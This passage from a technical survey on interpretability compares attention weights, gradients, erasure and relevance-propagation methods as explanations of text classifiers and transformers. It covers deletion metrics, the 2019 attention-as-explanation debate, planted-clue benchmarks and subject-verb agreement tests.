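Their example uses two linear models with four inputs, all equal to 1. The weights are 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4 in the first model and 0, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2 in the second. In a linear model, the exact importance of each input is its weight times its value, so the explanation is perfect for both models. Deleting inputs from most to least important lowers the first model's output by 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0, an average of 0.75. The second model's output drops by 0.7, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0, an average of 0.90. The second model scores higher only because it relies on fewer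 inputs.

Interactions between inputs also change the range of possible AOPC scores. For a model that needs at least one input from each of two pairs, AOPC can range only from 0.325 to 0.6. For a model that needs both inputs from each pair, it can range from 0.65 to 0.925, so the worst possible explanation of the second model scores higher than the best possible explanation of the first.

The proposed correction rescales the score between the lowest and highest values that any deletion order can reach for that model and text:

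$$\text{NAOPC} = \frac{\text{AOPC} - \text{AOPC}_{\min}}{\text{AOPC}_{\max} - \text{AOPC}_{\min}}$$

Both linear models then score 1. In the one-head example, the limits are −1.72 and 1.97, so rescaling changes comprehensiveness from 0.69 to 0.65 for raw weights and from −0.11 to 0.44 for norm-weighted attention.

Trying all *N*! orders is feasible only for very short texts, so for longer ones Edin and colleagues find the limits with a beam search based on Zhou and Shah's. They tested twelve classifiers based on BERT, DistilBERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2. On short Yelp reviews, the upper limit was around 0.3 for one RoBERTa model and 0.8 for one BERT model, so a raw score of 0.25 would be nearly perfect for the RoBERTa model and poor for the BERT model. Edin and colleagues also found eleven studies at leading venues that compared unnormalised scores across models.

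Normalising mostly preserved the ranking of attribution methods within a model. On long Yelp reviews, the Kendall correlation between comprehensiveness rankings before and after normalising was 0.97 for methods and 0.87 for models. For sufficiency, it was 0.97 for methods but only 0.47 for models. On news articles, the correlation for the comprehensiveness ranking of models was only 0.25. Someone comparing attention with gradients within one model can therefore usually skip normalising, though the study covered too few models to guarantee this.

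The beam search needs about *BN*² forward passes, where *B* is the number of partial orders it keeps and *N* is the number of tokens. With *B* = 5 and BERT on an A100 GPU, a text of 100 tokens took about a minute and one of 512 tokens took about ten minutes. The news classifiers needed *B* = 1,000. Edin and colleagues suspect that these models use groups of words that must be removed together before the output changes, but they did not test this.

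### The faithfulness violation test

Liu and colleagues test whether a score gets the direction of a word's effect right. They take the token $x^*$ with the largest absolute score $w(x^*)$, remove it and record the change in the model's confidence, $\Delta C = f(x) - f(x \setminus x^*)$. The explanation fails if the two signs differ:

$$\text{Violation} = 1 \ \text{ if } \ w(x^*) \cdot \Delta C < 0, \ \text{ otherwise } 0$$

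In the one-head example, if we use the logit instead of confidence, raw attention weights fail the test because their top token is the start token, and removing it raises the logit. Norm-weighted attention also fails because its top token is "not". Attention times gradient passes because its top token is "good".

Liu and colleagues ran the test on six tasks and nine datasets. The table gives the share of violations, with two other measures for comparison. "Older models" combine an attention layer with a recurrent or convolutional network. The two transformers, VisualBERT and LXMERT, answer questions about images.

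| Score | Violations, older models | Violations, transformers | Comprehensiveness, transformers | Rank correlation, transformers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.425 | 0.468 | 0.028 | 0.000 |
| Raw weights | 0.309 | 0.454 | 0.136 | 0.360 |
| Norm-weighted attention | 0.244 | 0.423 | 0.146 | 0.136 |
| Attention rollout | – | 0.434 | 0.073 | 0.105 |
| Attention × gradient | 0.069 | 0.287 | 0.127 | 0.131 |
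| Chefer and colleagues' method | – | 0.212 | 0.318 | 0.434 |
| Gradient × input | 0.121 | 0.501 | 0.090 | 0.321 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.095 | 0.419 | 0.120 | 0.318 |

In the transformers, the token with the largest raw weight lowered the model's confidence in almost half of the cases, hardly better than a random choice. Rank correlation would have missed this, because it scores raw weights (0.360) well above attention times gradient (0.131). The gradient references are no safer, since gradient × input did worse than random in the transformers. In the older models, such violations also became more common as Liu and colleagues added layers. These results are from 2022, and neither transformer generates text from left to right.

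Liu and colleagues attribute the failures of raw and norm-weighted attention mainly to the missing sign. They tested this by multiplying the weights by the full gradient, by its sign alone and by its absolute value alone, and the results support their explanation only in part.

| Score | Yelp reviews | News topics | Questions about images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw weights | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| Weights × sign of gradient | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.27 |
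| Weights × absolute gradient | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.25 |
| Weights × gradient | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.06 |

The absolute gradient adds no sign, yet it removed at least as many violations as the sign did. Chefer and colleagues' method clips negative scores to zero, but it had the fewest violations among the transformer scores. Much of the improvement must therefore come from picking a better top token.

The test examines only one token per text and counts a tiny effect in the wrong direction as heavily as a large one. It also has the problems that come with removal. It works best alongside a measure of the whole ranking.

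### Controls and reporting

A benchmark score means little without the score an uninformed method would get, which differs between models. In the subject-verb agreement test, random token scores placed a subject token in the top two 8 percent of the time on the smaller BERT and 28 percent of the time on GPT-2 small. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* attributes the gap to the tokenizers, which give BERT longer inputs. It averages the random baseline over ten runs and reports the spread.

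Random scores are a weak baseline. A position baseline ranks tokens by a fixed rule, such as closeness to the end of the text. In many short sentences the subject comes right before the verb, and this rule would find it without access to the model. A frequency baseline ranks rare words first. It is especially relevant to norm-weighted attention, because Kobayashi and colleagues found that rarer words have longer vectors in BERT. If human annotators also tend to mark rare content words, norm-weighted attention could match their marks without reflecting what the model used.

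Hase and colleagues use random search as a stricter control for deletion measures. Random search tries many random sets of tokens and keeps the best, with the same compute budget as the method under test. Of the methods they compared, including LIME and integrated gradients, only their own local search consistently beat it.

Several seeds are necessary because a model's response to unnatural inputs depends partly on its random starting weights. Edin and colleagues recommend normalising deletion scores even when comparing models that differ only in their seed. A study that trains its own classifiers should repeat the whole comparison for each seed and report the spread. A study of one published model can't do this, but it can vary the prompts, the sample of texts and the removal method.

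Sarpong and Commey argue that an attribution can only be interpreted along with the choices behind it: what it means for a feature to be absent, the reference input, the path from there to the real input, the set of perturbed inputs, and the rule for dividing credit between layers. A comparison with attention also needs:

- the source of the known answer, and the evidence that the model uses it
- the exact attention-based score, with its layers, heads and row
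- whether the ranking includes the start token and other special tokens
- how the experimenter removed tokens, and whether the output was a logit, a probability or a logit difference
- whether the scores and effects kept their signs
- the formula for each measure, with *k* or the deletion steps
- the number of texts, and whether they include the model's wrong answers
- the same measures for the random, position and frequency baselines

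## Text classifiers, erasure tests and planted clues

The text classifiers in the 2019 dispute had a single attention layer, so the experimenters didn't have to choose a layer or a head. An encoder turns each token into a vector $h_t$, the attention layer averages these vectors using the weights $\alpha_t$, and the output layer turns the average into a verdict. With two classes, and leaving out a constant, the logit is

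$$\text{logit} = \theta \cdot \sum_t \alpha_t h_t = \sum_t \alpha_t\, (\theta \cdot h_t)$$

where $\theta$ is a learned vector. The logit is therefore a weighted average of token scores $\theta \cdot h_t$. In most of the experiments, the encoder was a BiLSTM, a recurrent network that reads the text once in each direction. Each $h_t$ can therefore hold information from any word in the text.

### Agreement with gradients and leave-one-out

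Jain and Wallace trained such models on ten datasets and used Kendall's rank correlation to compare the attention weights with two reference scores. For leave-one-out, they deleted each token and measured how much the predicted probabilities changed. Their gradient score is the absolute value of the derivative of the output with respect to the word's one-hot entry. By the chain rule, that derivative equals gradient × input. They held the attention weights fixed when computing it, so the score leaves out a word's influence on the weights.

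They also trained a simpler model that processes each word separately before the attention layer, so $h_t$ depends only on word *t*. Where the table gives a range, the average correlation differed between classes.

| Task | BiLSTM, gradient | BiLSTM, leave-one-out | Word-by-word model, gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences from film reviews (SST) | 0.38–0.40 | 0.33–0.34 | 0.69 |
| Full film reviews (IMDB) | 0.37 | 0.30–0.31 | 0.65–0.66 |
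| Hockey or baseball (20 Newsgroups) | 0.08–0.13 | 0.05–0.14 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Diabetes, from hospital discharge summaries | 0.38–0.47 | 0.38–0.44 | 0.68 |
| Questions about CNN articles | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another (SNLI) | 0.36–0.42 | 0.43–0.44 | 0.53–0.59 |

A correlation of 0.4 means that attention and the gradient put about 70 percent of token pairs in the same order, compared with 50 percent by chance. *An Analysis of Attention over Clinical Notes for Predictive Tasks* (2019) also found modest correlations for a BiLSTM on hospital notes and higher ones for the simpler model.

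The two reference scores, the gradient and leave-one-out, mostly agreed with each other, so their low correlations with attention are evidence against attention. Leave-one-out correlated more strongly with the gradient than with attention, by over 0.2 on average, except on SNLI. This partly answers the objection that Kendall's coefficient mostly measures the order of irrelevant words, because, as Jain and Wallace point out, such noise should also have lowered the agreement between the two reference scores. They concede that attention could still agree with both about the few most important words.

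### Different weights for the same prediction

Because the logit is a weighted average, many sets of weights give the same logit. Suppose a text has three tokens with scores of 2, 1 and 0. Weights of 0.49, 0.02 and 0.49 give a logit of 1.00 and a heat map that highlights the two outer tokens. Weights of 0.01, 0.98 and 0.01 give the same logit, but the heat map highlights the middle token. The average IMDB review has 179 tokens. Its weights must sum to 1 and produce the right logit, so they can change in 177 independent directions without affecting the prediction.

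The usual measure of the difference between two sets of weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares each with their average $m$:

$$\text{JSD}(\alpha, \beta) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_t \alpha_t \ln\frac{\alpha_t}{m_t} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_t \beta_t \ln\frac{\beta_t}{m_t}$$

It runs from 0 for identical weights to 0.69 for weights that have no token in common. In the example it is 0.60.

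Jain and Wallace looked for alternative attention weights that barely changed the output of their trained models. They first shuffled the weights of each text 100 times and recorded the median change in the output, which was often tiny even when the original weights had a clear peak. Then they searched for the weights that diverged most from the original while moving the output by no more than 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). Many texts had alternatives close to the maximum possible divergence of 0.69. For positive diabetes cases, however, shuffling changed the output a lot and the search found only similar weights, probably because a few words in the summary almost determine the diagnosis.

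Two situations can produce these results, and Jain and Wallace's search does not distinguish between them. If the BiLSTM has spread the information behind its prediction across the whole text, all the token scores are about equal, so any weights give about the same logit and the heat map has little to do with the prediction. If the scores differ, as in the three-token example, the alternative weights describe a calculation the model could have made but didn't. Jain and Wallace acknowledge that their trained attention layer might never produce the alternative weights.

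### The tests in the reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter ran four tests on two-class BiLSTM classifiers. In the simplest, they trained the classifier with equal attention weights on all tokens. On the two news datasets, this lowered the F1 score (which combines precision and recall, with 1 as a perfect result) by less than 0.01, so they dropped both, arguing that attention can't explain much in a model that doesn't need it. One of the dropped datasets was 20 Newsgroups, which has the lowest correlations in the table above.

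They also trained eight models that differed only in their random starting weights. On SST, the attention weights hardly varied between models. For negative diabetes cases they varied a lot, so finding very different alternative weights is less remarkable there.

Another test used the BiLSTM's attention weights in a second model that processes each word separately. If the weights mark informative words, the second model should do better with them than with equal weights.

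| F1 score | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM, learned weights | 0.775 | 0.938 | 0.831 | 0.902 |
| BiLSTM, equal weights | 0.706 | 0.899 | 0.822 | 0.879 |
| Word-by-word model, equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Word-by-word model, its own learned weights | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Word-by-word model, weights from the BiLSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
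| Word-by-word model, weights from the adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The adversary in the last row comes from their fourth test. They replaced the text-by-text search with a whole new model, trained to match the original model's predictions $\hat{y}_b$ while moving its attention weights $\alpha_a$ away from the original weights $\alpha_b$:

$$\mathcal{L} = \text{TVD}(\hat{y}_a, \hat{y}_b) - \lambda\, \text{KL}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b)$$

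TVD is the difference between the two predictions, KL (the Kullback-Leibler divergence) measures how far apart the weights are, and λ sets the balance between them. The best adversaries matched the original F1 scores, with predictions that differed by 0.014 to 0.036 on average and weights that diverged by 0.41 to 0.51. So a properly trained model can make nearly the same predictions with very different weights. This supports Jain and Wallace's main claim, although their search made this look easier than it is.

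The word-by-word model did much worse with the adversary's weights on three of the four datasets, and Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that the original weights contain information that the adversary's weights lack. But they chose a more extreme adversary for this test, and its F1 score on diabetes was only 0.690, so its weights there came from a worse model. Moreover, the test measures whether the weights mark useful words, not whether the BiLSTM used those words, so weights from a human annotator who had never seen the BiLSTM might pass too.

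*Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) applied the same adversarial training method to question answering and to sentence pairs like those in SNLI, but the method did not produce different attention weights. For trained models, the evidence that attention weights aren't unique therefore comes from classification.

### Removing weights until the decision flips

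Serrano and Smith tested a more modest claim, that the weights rank the vectors $h_t$ by their importance to the classifier. They set a weight to zero, rescaled the rest to sum to 1 and reran only the output layer, so the encoder's vectors stayed the same. Their classifiers sorted questions by topic and predicted review ratings, with five or ten classes. Some attended to words directly. Others, called hierarchical attention networks, attended to the words in each sentence and then to the sentences. For these, the tests covered only the sentence weights.

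Removing the largest weight usually changed the output more than removing a random one, and the exceptions were mostly texts where the two weights were almost equal. But in the hierarchical models with a recurrent encoder, neither removal changed the decision in 84 to 90 percent of texts. The single-head erasure formula implies that removing a vector has no effect if its score equals the weighted average, and a recurrent encoder can make many of the scores similar.

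They then removed weights one after another until the decision flipped, following four rankings: random, attention weight, the gradient of the top class's probability with respect to each weight, and the product of weight and gradient. A good ranking should flip the decision after few removals. Attention usually beat random order but lost to both gradient rankings. In each of the 16 models with an encoder, the gradient alone beat attention on at least 1.6 times as many texts as it lost on. In ten of the models, it needed fewer removals than attention on more than half of the texts.

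Even with a good ranking, the tests often had to remove a large fraction of the attention weights before the decision changed. In models that attended to hundreds of words, the few words with large weights were often not enough to account for the decision, so a heat map of the top five would have left out most of the evidence.

### What depends on the recurrent encoder

In both 2019 studies, attention looked better when the encoder mixed less information between words. In Jain and Wallace's experiments, attention's correlation with leave-one-out was about 0.375 higher on average with the word-by-word model. Serrano and Smith replaced the recurrent encoder with a convolutional one, in which each vector draws on only two neighbours on either side, and found that decisions flipped after far fewer removals. With no encoder, attention ranked the vectors about as well as gradients did, or better.

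Weak correlations, late flips and outputs that barely react to shuffled weights are therefore partly due to recurrent encoders, and don't show that attention weights are meaningless in every model. The weights can accurately reflect how a model uses the encoder's vectors but still mislead readers about which words matter. However, removing the encoder lowered accuracy by 1.5 to 6.4 percentage points in Serrano and Smith's models.

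The product of weight and gradient often found a smaller set of decisive vectors than the weights alone. This held for every encoder and even in the models without one, because the weight doesn't measure how the output layer uses a vector.

Transformers also attend to vectors that combine information from several words, so the mismatch between words and positions applies to them too. The correlation of 0.4 does not carry over, because the classifiers pass everything through one weighted average, whereas a transformer has many heads per layer and a residual stream that bypasses them.

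### Which gradient score makes a good reference

When gradients are used to evaluate attention, the choice of gradient score matters. Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020), in *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification*, compared gradient, erasure and simplification methods on a convolutional network, a recurrent network and BERT. They did not test attention or integrated gradients.

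They measured how well the scores agree with the words that human annotators marked, how far performance falls when the mask token replaces the highest-scoring words, and whether the scores indicate the model's confidence. They also measured whether models that process a text similarly get similar explanations, and whether a model's explanations are similar for texts it processes similarly. The table shows the average of these five measures on BERT, each scaled to run from 0 to 1.

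| Method | Sentence pairs | Film reviews | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.201 | 0.517 | 0.185 |
| Plain gradient, length | 0.781 | 0.687 | 0.696 |
| Gradient × input, length | 0.796 | 0.676 | 0.754 |
| Gradient × input, mean | 0.364 | 0.432 | 0.307 |
| LIME | 0.809 | 0.604 | 0.553 |
| Erasure | 0.523 | 0.323 | 0.556 |

The two versions of gradient × input differ only in whether they take the mean or the length of the vector of products for a token's coordinates. The mean is the usual dot product divided by the number of coordinates, so it ranks tokens exactly as signed gradient × input does. It scored about half as much as the length, or less, on two of the three tasks, and fell below random on film reviews. Atanasova and colleagues suspect that averaging smooths out differences between coordinates. The length also can't be negative, which may suit measures such as agreement with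 human annotation, where a word is either marked or not.

Erasure scored below random on film reviews too. These reviews average 835 tokens, so deleting one word may change almost nothing. Atanasova and colleagues found that gradient methods did best overall across tasks and models. That result partly reflects plausibility, since one of the five properties is agreement with people, but gradient methods also did best when the experimenters masked the top words.

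### Planting a clue that decides the label

A planted clue makes it possible to judge these scores without trusting any of them. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, developed a protocol for text classifiers:

1. Take a real dataset and add 20 percent more texts, each with a clue inserted at random positions and a label that depends only on the clue.
2. Train one model on the mixed data and another on the original data.
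3. Test both on new texts that all contain a clue. The first model should be right almost every time, and the second should do no better than chance.
4. Rank the tokens of each test text with every method and count how often the clue comes out on top.

Step 3 establishes that the clue is the known answer. If a model trained without clues scores 50 percent on these texts, nothing else in them predicts the label, so a model that scores close to 100 percent must be using the clue. In the experiments, the model trained with clues scored at least 99.7 percent in every case, and the model trained without them scored 50 percent. Accuracy on ordinary texts fell by at most 0.6 points, so the models were still doing the original task.

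The experimenters built three types of clue from made-up tokens such as #0 and #1. In the simplest, #0 indicates one label and #1 the other. In the second, these tokens indicate a label only if another special token is also present. In the third, both tokens appear and their order determines the label. For the last two types, the experimenters also inserted single clue tokens into some of the original texts without changing the labels, so that one token alone would not reveal the label.

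The score is the top-*k* overlap with the clue, where *k* is the number of tokens in the clue. With two-token clues, a score of 0.5 usually means that the method found only one of the tokens. The results below are for IMDB, where texts are long.

| Model and method | One token | Token in context | Ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, plain gradient (length) | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| LSTM, gradient × input | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.81 |
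| LSTM, integrated gradients | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| LSTM, LIME | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.80 |
| BERT, plain gradient (length) | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| BERT, gradient × input | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| BERT, integrated gradients | 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| BERT, LIME | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.71 |

(The integrated gradients start from an unknown-word token for the LSTM and from the mask token for BERT.)

All four methods found a one-token clue in the LSTM, so that test alone would not distinguish them. With two-token clues, the plain gradient was close to perfect on BERT but found only about half of the clue in the LSTM. On the toxicity dataset, covering a token-in-context clue took an average of 26 tokens from the top of the ranking for the LSTM and 2 for BERT. Bastings and colleagues suggest that BERT's residual connections make its gradients less noisy. Their results come from a single training run, so small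 differences in the table may not be real.

Gradient × input may have failed on BERT because BERT applies layer normalisation to each token's embedding before the first layer, which would push the score close to zero for every token. This could also explain why integrated gradients from a zero baseline scored the same as gradient × input, to two decimals, in all nine combinations of dataset and clue. Every point on the path from that baseline is a scaled-down copy of the real embedding, and normalisation turns each copy back into the same vector. The study did not test this explanation, which is an inference from BERT's design.

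For their 2019 correlations, Jain and Wallace used the absolute value of gradient × input as the gradient score. On an LSTM, that method found every one-token clue on all three datasets, so it was a reasonable reference for recurrent networks, though it would have been a poor one for BERT.

Bastings and colleagues didn't test attention, citing the earlier argument by Bastings and Filippova. But Step 4 needs only a ranking of the tokens, so any attention-based score could go through the same protocol. Norm-weighted attention would need an extra control, because a made-up token might score highly just for being rare. Inserting another made-up token that predicts nothing would check for this.

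In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) test attention, saliency maps for images, and models trained to select their own evidence, and report failures among these methods. They flip a share of the labels at random so that a model needs the planted clue to predict them accurately. If a label stays the same with probability *r*, a model that ignores the clue has an expected accuracy of at most max(*r*, 1 − *r*). With *r* = 0.5, that limit is 50 percent, and the chance that such a model classifies at least 600 of 1,000 test texts correctly is below one in a billion.

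The absence of a planted clue can also be evidence. If a nonsense word appears only in positive reviews, a model can call a review negative because the word is missing, and no token in that review correctly explains the prediction. A benchmark should therefore mark every position where a clue could have appeared, or plant a different clue in each class.

### Relevance propagation and leave-one-out on BERT

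You et al. (2025) returned to leave-one-out, this time on BERT. They tested in which of the model's 12 layers treating the attention weights as constants brings layer-wise relevance propagation closer to leave-one-out. They started from AttnLRP, which sends part of the relevance back through the softmax, and switched to constant weights in one layer at a time. On SST, the gain was largest around layers 6 and 10. When they switched the layers cumulatively from the bottom up, the correlation with leave-one-out rose steeply from layer 6. In the early layers, AttnLRP's own rule was sometimes better.

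They attribute this to flat attention patterns in several middle and late layers. If a head's pre-softmax scores are large but similar, its weights are almost equal, and the slope of the softmax poorly predicts the effect of removing a token.

The constant-weight method still passes relevance through the value vectors and the feed-forward blocks, so it doesn't show that attention itself explains the prediction. Attention rollout ignores both, and its correlation with leave-one-out was 0.08 on SST and 0.04 on IMDB, compared with 0.52 and 0.26 for the constant-weight method.

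You et al. also ran a deletion test in both orders, much like the replacement test of Achtibat et al. The table gives the gap between the two results, and a larger gap is better.

| Method | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.78 | 3.14 |
| Relevance propagation, constant attention | 0.79 | 6.75 |
| AttnLRP | 0.83 | 6.36 |
| Attention rollout | 0.35 | 1.47 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.12 | −0.72 |

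Rollout did better than integrated gradients on both datasets and worse than everything else. On SST, AttnLRP slightly beat the constant-weight method, although it correlated less than half as well with leave-one-out. On IMDB, both forms of relevance propagation separated important from unimportant tokens about twice as well as leave-one-out, probably because full reviews contain many redundant words, whose importance is missed when words are deleted one at a time. A low correlation with leave-one-out on long texts is therefore weak evidence against a method, including rollout. The gap of 1.47 in the deletion test is better evidence that rollout misses much of what this BERT model used.

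## Grammar tasks where the deciding word is known

Experimenters can plant a clue so that they know which word a classifier uses, but this requires altering the texts and training a model on them. In ordinary sentences, grammar can determine the deciding word. In "The keys to the cabinet are", the verb agrees with "keys", and "cabinet" is an attractor, a noun of the opposite number between the subject and the verb. A model that copied the number of the nearest noun would get this sentence wrong, so a correct answer is some evidence that the model used the subject.

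The quantity to explain is the logit difference between the two verb forms. It equals the log of the ratio of their probabilities, so the rest of the vocabulary drops out:

$$\text{logit}_{\text{are}} - \text{logit}_{\text{is}} = \ln \frac{p(\text{are})}{p(\text{is})}$$

A word that raises the logits of "are" and "is" equally therefore scores zero. For the plain gradient, the experimenter has to subtract one logit from the other before computing the gradient's length, because two gradients can have the same length but point in different directions.

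### Attention rollout against blanking out words

Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout and flow by training a small transformer to predict whether a missing verb is singular or plural. The model had 6 layers with 8 heads each, read the input in both directions, and predicted from a classification token with 96 percent accuracy. On 2,000 sentences, they compared that token's attention scores at each layer with two reference scores, the gradient and blank-out. Blank-out replaces a token with an unknown-word token and measures the change in the probability of the correct answer. The table shows the average Spearman correlations.

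| Reference and score | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blank-out, raw weights | 0.69 | 0.10 | −0.11 | −0.09 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Blank-out, rollout | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Blank-out, flow | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Gradient, raw weights | 0.53 | 0.16 | −0.06 | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.46 |
| Gradient, rollout | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
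| Gradient, flow | 0.22 | 0.31 | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.61 |

In the last layer, rollout and flow agree with blank-out far better than raw weights do. But raw weights from the first layer, where each position still holds mostly its own word, do almost as well as either (0.69). Much of rollout's advantage therefore comes from comparing it with raw weights from a badly chosen layer. Agreement also varied a lot between sentences, with a spread of about 0.25 around the average for rollout and up to 0.52 for raw weights.

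The drop from 0.69 to 0.32 in the first layer is odd. Rollout differs from raw attention in that layer only by mixing in the identity matrix, which halves all the classification token's weights and then adds 0.5 to its weight on itself. This cannot change the order of the other tokens, so the whole drop must come from the rank of the classification token. That token's minimum share under rollout falls from 0.5 after one layer to less than 0.02 after six, so part of rollout's improvement with depth may just be the classification token moving down the ranking.

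Abnar and Zuidema chose the task because its deciding word is known, but they checked the methods against that word on only a few examples. In one sentence, changing "article" to "articles" flipped the model's decision, and rollout and flow both gave high scores to "article" and to the attractor "systems". In a sentence the model got wrong, both methods highlighted a plural noun that was not the verb's subject, which could explain the error.

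They also tested a sentiment classifier, DistilBERT (a smaller version of BERT), on 100 film-review sentences, using only gradients as the reference.

| Score | Layer 1 | Layer 3 | Layer 5 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw weights | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| Rollout | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Flow | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.14 |

All of these correlations are close to zero, and the differences between methods are small for a sample of 100. The model changed along with the task, so the sentiment task may not be the only reason for the drop.

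### Value zeroing

*Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (Mohebbi, Zuidema and colleagues, 2023) tested attention directly against a known answer, the cue word that determines another word's form. The test used 4,276 sentences from BLiMP, a collection of sentence pairs that differ in one point of grammar. The sentences covered subject-verb agreement, determiners ("these museums") and reflexive pronouns ("Many teenagers were helping themselves"). Mohebbi and colleagues masked the word whose form was in question, used an automatic parser to find its cue word, and measured how highly each method scored the cue from the masked position. BERT chose the right form 96 percent of the time before fine-tuning and 99 percent after it.

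Their own score, value zeroing, removes a token's content from one layer. It sets the value vector of token *j* to zero in every head, recomputes the layer's output at position *i*, and measures how far that output has turned:

$$C_{ij} = 1 - \cos\left(\tilde{x}_i^{\neg j},\ \tilde{x}_i\right)$$

Here $\tilde{x}_i$ is the normal output and $\tilde{x}_i^{\neg j}$ is the output without token *j*'s value vector. The queries and keys stay the same, so the attention weights do too, whereas erasure lets them readjust. The score also includes the residual connection, layer normalisation and the feed-forward block.

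In the one-head example, without the rest of the layer, value zeroing gives 0.32 to "not", 0.16 to "good", 0.008 to "film" and 0.001 to the start token. Norm-weighted attention ranks the tokens the same way but gives "film" more than half the score of "not". Value zeroing gives "film" a score near zero because removing it shortens the head's output without changing its direction much. Like the other scores that do not depend on the model's output, value zeroing doesn't show whether a token favours "are" or "is".

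Raw attention weights did worse than random scores at highlighting the cue words. Norm-weighted attention did much better, and value zeroing did best in every layer. Value zeroing also did best on RoBERTa and ELECTRA, two other models in BERT's family.

Mohebbi and colleagues ran two further checks. In the first, they trained a simple classifier to predict singular or plural from the masked position's vector at each layer, then correlated its success across layers with the score each method gave the cue word at those layers. The second check used blank-out. Each cell gives the Spearman correlation before and after fine-tuning BERT.

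| Score | With the classifier's success | With blank-out |
|---|---|---|
| Random | −0.07 / −0.02 | −0.01 / 0.00 |
| Raw weights | 0.10 / 0.08 | −0.10 / −0.07 |
| Norm-weighted attention | 0.52 / 0.56 | 0.19 / 0.14 |
| Norm-weighted, with residual connection and layer normalisation | 0.12 / 0.17 | −0.08 / −0.17 |
| ALTI | −0.01 / −0.12 | 0.17 / 0.19 |
| Value zeroing | 0.65 / 0.64 | 0.26 / 0.31 |

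The correlations in the classifier column are rough because they compare only a dozen layers. Before fine-tuning, gradient × input had a correlation of −0.96 in that column, because its scores for the cue word shrink from the bottom layer to the top while the classifier gets better. Mohebbi and colleagues therefore consider gradients unsuitable for analysing single layers.

Adding the residual connection to norm-weighted attention made it worse, possibly because the residual term is much larger than the others. In a follow-up, *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* (2021), Kobayashi and colleagues compared the length of the vector a position receives from other tokens with the length of the vector it keeps from itself. The share from other tokens was well below the 0.5 that rollout assumes. Mohebbi and colleagues reply that the vector a position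 keeps already contains information from other tokens, collected in earlier layers.

The blank-out column uses scores combined across layers with rollout, so its entry for raw weights is attention rollout. Its correlation is −0.10, against 0.71 in Abnar and Zuidema's experiment, although both experiments tested agreement and used a blank-out reference. The larger, more general model used here probably explains some of the difference. In the sentence "The pictures of some hat [were] scaring Marcus", blanking out "pictures" removed BERT's confidence almost completely (0.99). Value zeroing highlighted "pictures", but attention-based scores highlighted the classification token and gradient methods highlighted "hat", the attractor.

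Even value zeroing correlates only weakly with blank-out (0.31), but a rank correlation depends mostly on unimportant words, so the cue-word test is more informative.

### ALTI-Logit against erasure

Ferrando and colleagues tested ALTI-Logit, which divides the logit difference among the input tokens, on a wider set of BLiMP tasks. They dropped two agreement tasks because many of the sentences began with words such as "many" or "most", which indicate the number without the subject. Mohebbi and colleagues kept one of these tasks, so the word they treated as the cue may not always have been the only clue.

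The table gives the mean reciprocal rank of the deciding word on GPT-2 small, where 1 means the word always ranked first. "No mixing" is ALTI-Logit without the matrices that trace each position back to the input tokens.

| Task | Distance to cue, in tokens | ALTI-Logit | No mixing | Erasure | Plain gradient | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verb, with a distracting noun | 3.9 | 0.949 | 0.802 | 0.557 | 0.617 | 0.488 |
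| Reflexive pronoun, number | 3.2 | 0.976 | 0.817 | 0.963 | 0.675 | 0.716 |
| Noun after "this" or "these" | 1.0 | 0.646 | 0.737 | 0.350 | 0.363 | 0.459 |
| The same, with an adjective between | 2.1 | 0.807 | 0.951 | 0.610 | 0.263 | 0.397 |
| "Hated by the teachers" or "pie" | 3.3 | 0.499 | 0.386 | 0.492 | 0.751 | 0.381 |
| "Also" or "ever" after "even" | 3.2 | 0.417 | 0.445 | 0.663 | 0.785 | 0.599 |

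Tracing information through the layers helped when the cue was several tokens away from the answer and hurt when it was next to it. On average, the methods of Ferrando and colleagues aligned better with the evidence than gradients and erasure did, but their claim that this held consistently is too strong. ALTI-Logit did worse than random on the last task, and the plain gradient did best on the last two.

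### A benchmark that marked the wrong subject

The same study used longer agreement sentences from real text, but their labels were wrong because the benchmark marked the first subject in each sentence as the known answer. In "When the senator speaks, the reporters near the door listen", this rule marks "senator" as the word that decides the form of "listen", so a method that correctly found "reporters" would lose points.

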